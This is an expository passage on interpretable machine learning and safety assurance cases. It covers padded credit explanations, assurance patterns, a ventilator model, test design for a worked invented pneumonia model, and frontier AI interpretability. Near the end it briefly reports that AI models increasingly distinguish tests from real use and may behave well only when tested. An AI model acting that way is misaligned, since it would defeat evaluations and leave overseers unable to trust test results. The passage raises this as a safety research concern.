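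Zhong and colleagues argue that this risk may keep companies using opaque models, and propose a way to explain decisions while revealing as little as possible. Their method is for models made of rules, such as "refuse if income is below $5,000". Let $r$ be the set of conditions in the rule that led to the refusal. They call an explanation $e$ faithful if it contains all of those conditions, even if it adds others that are true of the applicant. The computer then looks for the explanation that fits the fewest past cases:

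$$\min_{e}\ \#\{i:\text{case } i \text{ meets every condition in } e\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\subseteq e,\ \ |e|-|r|\le l$$

Here $l$ is the largest number of conditions the lender may add. For a 19-year-old applicant, the explanation might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The model refuses everyone who fits that description, but a competitor learns nothing from it about how the model treats older people with low incomes.

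Zhong and colleagues compared padded explanations with bare rules on three credit datasets, using a simulated attacker who submitted up to 2,000 applications. On all three, the padded explanations covered fewer of the other refused applicants. On two, they usually made the attacker's copy of the lender's model less accurate, sometimes leaving it hardly better than if the lender had explained nothing. The benefit was less clear on the third. Explanations from the post-hoc method LIME wrongly covered about 20%, 16% and 3% of the applicants the model approved in the three datasets.

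The padded explanations are accurate in that sense, but they can mislead the applicant. The 19-year-old might wait two years, apply again with the same income and get a second refusal. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for older people, and then quoted the first. That model would give the same answers, so age still would not affect the result. In the previous section, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev treated unnecessary conditions in explanations as a defect, and here the lender adds them deliberately.

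Such an explanation would probably fall short under both American and European law. The commentary on Regulation B calls for the factors that the system actually scored. A lender that cited age would also be giving a reason that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts, even though its model never used age. The Court of Justice suggested telling people what would have changed the result, and a different age would not have changed it. An accurate explanation would be that an income of $5,000 would have removed this reason for refusal. That is more useful to the applicant but reveals the exact threshold to competitors.

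Secrecy also makes a model's faults harder to find. The clinicians who found the cancer fault in the UK liver score could run its formulas themselves. An applicant who is refused credit and given one padded reason cannot test the credit model that way.

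## What an interpretability claim should have to establish

None of these rules requires an organization to show that a readable model, or a good explanation, prevents harm. Safety engineers already use assurance cases to show this kind of thing, and some regulators require them. The UK, for example, requires safety cases in nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Several researchers have worked out what an assurance case needs when interpretability is part of the argument.

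### An argument that a model is interpretable

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which boxes hold claims and arrows lead from each claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. The top box holds the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Before filling in the rest, developers have to write down why they need interpretability. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that can tolerate no accidents and therefore needs people to be able to predict the model's behavior in advance.

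The top claim depends on the right method, context and format. Ward and Habli fill in the diagram for a DeepMind system that helps diagnose eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral.

| Claim in the diagram | How the eye system meets it |
|---|---|
| Method: the right kind of interpretability | Doctors can follow the system's overall logic, which resembles their own |
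| Method: faithful to the model | The map is a real step in the calculation, not a later reconstruction |
| Context: the right time | The map comes with every diagnosis |
| Context: the right setting | Doctors can see it in the clinic |
| Context: the right audience | It goes to the eye doctors who act on the diagnosis |
| Format: suited to that audience | Doctors already use such maps in their work |

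Neither network is readable, so doctors can check only the map that passes between them. The evidence at the bottom of the diagram is the map and the system's structure, with no test of whether doctors notice a wrongly drawn map or whether the second network uses the map as a doctor would. The pattern allows such tests, and Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead people. They also say practitioners still need to try the pattern out.

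*Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that "sufficiently interpretable" applies only to a particular time, setting and audience. A model can be sufficiently interpretable and still be unsafe, since the pneumonia model with the asthma fault could satisfy every row of the table. Ward and Habli intend their pattern as one part of a wider safety case. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, provide patterns for arguing that a machine learning component is safe.

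### What explanation contributes in health care

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of a wider case for a model that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

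Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. On their intensive care records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They therefore chose the network and added post-hoc explanations. They did not try an explainable boosting machine, which might have narrowed the gap.

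Jia and colleagues split the validation of a medical model into three parts. Performance, meaning scores on test data, is necessary but not sufficient. Technical validation checks that the software works correctly and gives the same output for the same input, and they see no role for explanation there. Clinical validation checks that the output makes medical sense. Explanation can help here by showing whether the model relies on factors that doctors consider relevant, and whether changing one or two inputs is enough to reverse a prediction.

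The network's most influential inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply and the ventilator mode, while ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. Doctors found this reassuring. For one patient, at least five inputs had to change before the prediction flipped, though Jia and colleagues accept that one patient cannot show the model is robust. They also used an explanation method to trace one wrong prediction partly to past patients who had needed the tube put back, and they removed such patients from the training data.

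A ranking of inputs is weak evidence that a model has learned the right relations, because it shows how much an input matters but not in which direction. A ranking would not have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, since doctors also consider asthma important. Another doubt is that doctors choose the ventilator mode, so the network may partly have learned to recognize patients whose doctors were already preparing to remove the tube. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own, and that a model like theirs will often need a clinical trial.

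### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three ways to test interpretability and argue that researchers should choose the one that fits their claim. The most demanding test has real people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. They would compare the model's explanations with those that human experts write for the same cases. They allow a shortened task because experts have little time.

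Researchers can run an easier test with laypeople and a simplified task. They might show participants an explanation and an input, then ask them to predict the model's output or say which change would alter it. The apartment and sparrow experiments were tests of this kind.

The cheapest test uses no human subjects and measures a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules or the complexity penalty in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly once someone has shown that people can use models of that type. A count of curves can therefore support a claim that one algorithm finds smaller models than another, but not a claim that doctors will catch a dangerous error, because that claim is about real people doing a real task.

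### Nine claims about one model

In this invented example, a hospital wants an additive model to advise its emergency doctors on which pneumonia patients can go home. The model has 12 curves and no pair terms. It estimates each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and advises treatment at home if the estimate is below 2%. The hospital wants to claim that patients will do at least as well as they do now, partly because doctors can read the model and override bad advice.

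Ward and Habli's pattern covers how people interpret the model, and Jia and colleagues add tests of the model itself. Most of the remaining claims come from faults that people found in the pneumonia, liver and welfare models.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it | What readability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live software runs the published model | Recalculation of live cases from patients' charts | An unexplained mismatch | Makes checking cheaper |
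| Emergency doctors can follow it | Doctors predict its output for new cases | Many get the direction or size wrong | This is the claim itself |
| Its curves are stable | Refits on resampled records and with other methods | A curve changes direction | Makes the check necessary |
| Specialists find the curves plausible | Expectations that they write down in advance | They approve fake curves just as readily | Makes the check possible |
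| The doctors catch planted errors | A randomized test on realistic cases | They do no better than with the estimate alone | Makes the check possible |
| It predicts the right thing | Outcomes of patients treated at home | Low risk depends on hospital care | Can prompt the question |
| It is accurate elsewhere and in subgroups | Records from other hospitals, split by group | More deaths than predicted in some group | Nothing |
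| Its worst outputs have known limits | A calculation over all possible inputs | A patient in clear danger gets a low estimate | The simple structure makes checking cheaper |
| Someone monitors its use | Records of advice, decisions and outcomes, with a rule for stopping | Harm could continue unnoticed | Nothing |

### Claims that involve a reader

To test whether the emergency doctors can follow the model, the hospital could show each doctor the curves and a new patient, then ask what would change the advice. For example, the model might advise sending home a patient with total log-odds of −4.3, a risk of about 1.3%. If the patient starts breathing faster and the breathing-rate curve adds 0.5, the total rises to −3.8, a risk of about 2.2%, and the advice changes. A doctor who cannot work this out using whatever chart the hospital provides is relying on the total, not the curves.

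The hospital could check stability by refitting the model 200 times on random resamples of its records. Suppose the asthma curve lowers the log-odds by 0.3 to 0.5 every time, while the contribution of fast breathing for the same patient ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The asthma curve is then stable, though still dangerous for this use. The breathing curve varies because breathing rate and blood oxygen are related, and each refit can divide their shared effect differently. The hospital should combine these two curves or warn doctors not to read them separately.

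Specialists can explain almost any curve once they have seen it, just as the data scientist decided that a meaningless spike at age 38 "makes sense". The hospital could instead ask lung specialists from outside the project to write down, before they see the model, whether each input should raise or lower the risk and by roughly how much. It could also mix a few fake curves with the real ones and measure how often the specialists notice them. The specialists may still approve a wrong curve, as doctors would have with beta-carotene.

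Whether the doctors catch errors matters most here, since the hospital is counting on them to override bad advice. Researchers could take past cases and alter the model so that confusion, a danger sign in pneumonia, lowers the predicted risk. Half of the doctors would see only the estimate, and the other half would see the curves as well. Suppose that 40% of decisions follow the wrong advice without the curves, and the hospital hopes that the curves reduce this to 30%. The number of decisions on altered cases needed in each group is about

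$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.24+0.21}{0.01}\approx 353$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If each doctor judges 20 cases and two of them contain the error, the test needs about 180 doctors per group, and more if some doctors are consistently better at this than others. Several hospitals would have to cooperate. Planting more errors per doctor would shrink the test, but it would also make the doctors more suspicious than they are on an ordinary shift.

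The researchers should also count how often doctors reject good advice. Otherwise, a display that makes doctors doubt all advice would look successful. They could test whether doctors do better with an inherently interpretable model by adding a third group that uses an opaque model with post-hoc explanations.

### Claims that a simple structure makes cheaper to check

Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation in checking that software works correctly. That seems right for post-hoc explanations, but an additive model is a set of tables, so a clerk can recalculate its output. Doing this for 300 randomly chosen patients takes 3,600 lookups, 12 for each patient. If all 300 totals match, the true rate of mismatches is probably below 1%.

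The clerk should recalculate from the patient's chart, not from the numbers the software received. If the laboratory reports a blood test in one unit and the curve expects another, the software applies the right curve to the wrong number, and a recalculation from the software's own inputs would match its output and miss the error. The hospital could also check an opaque model against the chart by typing the chart values into a second copy, but a patients' group without a copy could not.

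A computer can also find the worst outputs by adding up the extremes of the curves, without data from new patients. Suppose doctors specify that nobody with blood oxygen below 90% should go home. The model starts from −3.2, and its oxygen curve adds at least 1.5 for these patients. If the other 11 curves are at their lowest, they subtract 3.1. The total is −4.8, a risk of about 0.8%, so the model could advise sending such a patient home.

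The hospital might never have seen such a patient, and the combination may even be medically impossible. But the hospital can easily remove the danger by adding a fixed rule outside the model that blocks the advice whenever oxygen is below 90%. Jia and colleagues treat such controls as a separate part of safety, and give the example of an online triage service in which certain words always trigger an emergency response.

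### Claims that reading cannot settle

The hospital's records show how most of the sicker patients fared in hospital, but the decision depends on how they would fare at home. Death is also too narrow a measure. A healthy 25-year-old who needs oxygen for two days may have a 0.5% risk of dying in hospital and still be in danger at home. The advice could therefore be wrong even if every curve were correct for predicting deaths. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a mismatched objective, and give the example of a system that optimizes cholesterol control without considering whether patients will take their medicine.

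Past patients who were sent home provide only partial evidence, because doctors chose them for looking well. A better test would make the model's advice available on randomly chosen shifts and compare deaths, emergency returns and intensive care admissions between shifts with and without it. The odd asthma curve might lead someone to ask whether the model has the right target, but answering that requires data on outcomes.

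Checking a model's accuracy in a subgroup takes many records. Suppose records from other hospitals include 200 patients with asthma whom the model would send home, with an average predicted risk of 1%, and two of them died, as predicted. The 95% upper limit on their true risk is still about 3.6%, well above the 2% cutoff. If those hospitals also treated asthma patients aggressively, even 20,000 such records would not reveal the fault.

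Monitoring is the last protection, and it works slowly. Suppose the hospital sends home 2,000 patients a year on the model's advice and expects 20 deaths. It decides to stop using the model if deaths in a year reach 30, which would happen by chance in about one year in 45 if the predictions were right. If the true risk were double the predicted risk, deaths would probably reach 30 after about nine months, about 15 more than the model predicted for that period. A smaller hospital would take longer to notice the same problem. An opaque model would need the same trial, outside records and stopping rule, though staff could probably trace a problem faster in the additive model.

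### Objections to asking for so much

All this is expensive, and a hospital that cannot afford it might do without a simple score that would have helped its patients. But the hospital needs to test its readers only if it relies on them for safety. If it relies instead on a trial and monitoring, as London recommends for opaque models, it can skip the planted errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also think explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the system in real use.

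Hospitals could also share the work. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large grid of real tasks and types of model, which would record results such as how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could use the grid to learn which cheap tests predict success on the real task, though Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that filling it in would be costly.

An assurance case can also become mere paperwork. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn of "pathological coherence", in which a case looks convincing because its writers have left out awkward facts or drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly. They add that AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody understands. The invented hospital could produce such a case by defining its target as "death under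 usual care", which would make its claim about the target true but useless. Stating in advance what would defeat each claim makes this harder, especially if outsiders run the tests, but the hospital could still choose easy claims.

If a model's readability is offered as a safeguard, the safety case should have to show that its curves are stable and that doctors understand them. These tests come from the safety claim, not from the type of model, so a company that offers post-hoc explanations as a safeguard should have to pass them too, and also show that its explanations match its model. Both kinds of model need the evidence on targets, subgroups and monitoring, and limits on the worst outputs are usually harder to prove for the opaque one. Advocates of simple models might still object that the list is harder on additive models, because the two tests don't apply to an opaque model without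 curves. They would be partly right. If the hospital shows doctors the curves, they will draw conclusions from them, so it has to check the curves' stability even if its safety case never cites readability.

### The same question for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, don't have curves that people can read. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal workings of these neural networks, and some hope this will help people predict and control them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that current techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but Bengio and colleagues say nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that a general-purpose AI system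 will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

They also report that testing has become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look good in ordinary tests, as would a model with the asthma fault. This gives developers a reason to look inside. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of looking inside. It also lists instability among the problems of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into separate features. The features can differ between training runs, as an additive model's curves can between refits.

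Even showing that the live system is still the one people examined is hard. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. A safety case for the old version may not hold for the new one.

Barrett and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that the person deciding whether to use a model should have to show an understanding of the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. They should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. In one test, they would respond to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system, much as a doctor might face a planted error. They could rely on experts for parts they cannot follow, but would have to justify that reliance. They would also have to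 list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

This differs from the understanding that interpretable models offer. An executive could pass every test without knowing how the model works inside, provided the safety argument does not depend on that knowledge.

The researchers tried their method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, but it covered the developer's internal use of its own model. It also addressed harms that reviewers interpreted as exceeding $1 billion, while the robotics company's limit was $10 million. The team could not justify using the agent as first planned, so it narrowed the decision to investing in controls and evidence before deciding on deployment. The team also designed tests of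 the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.
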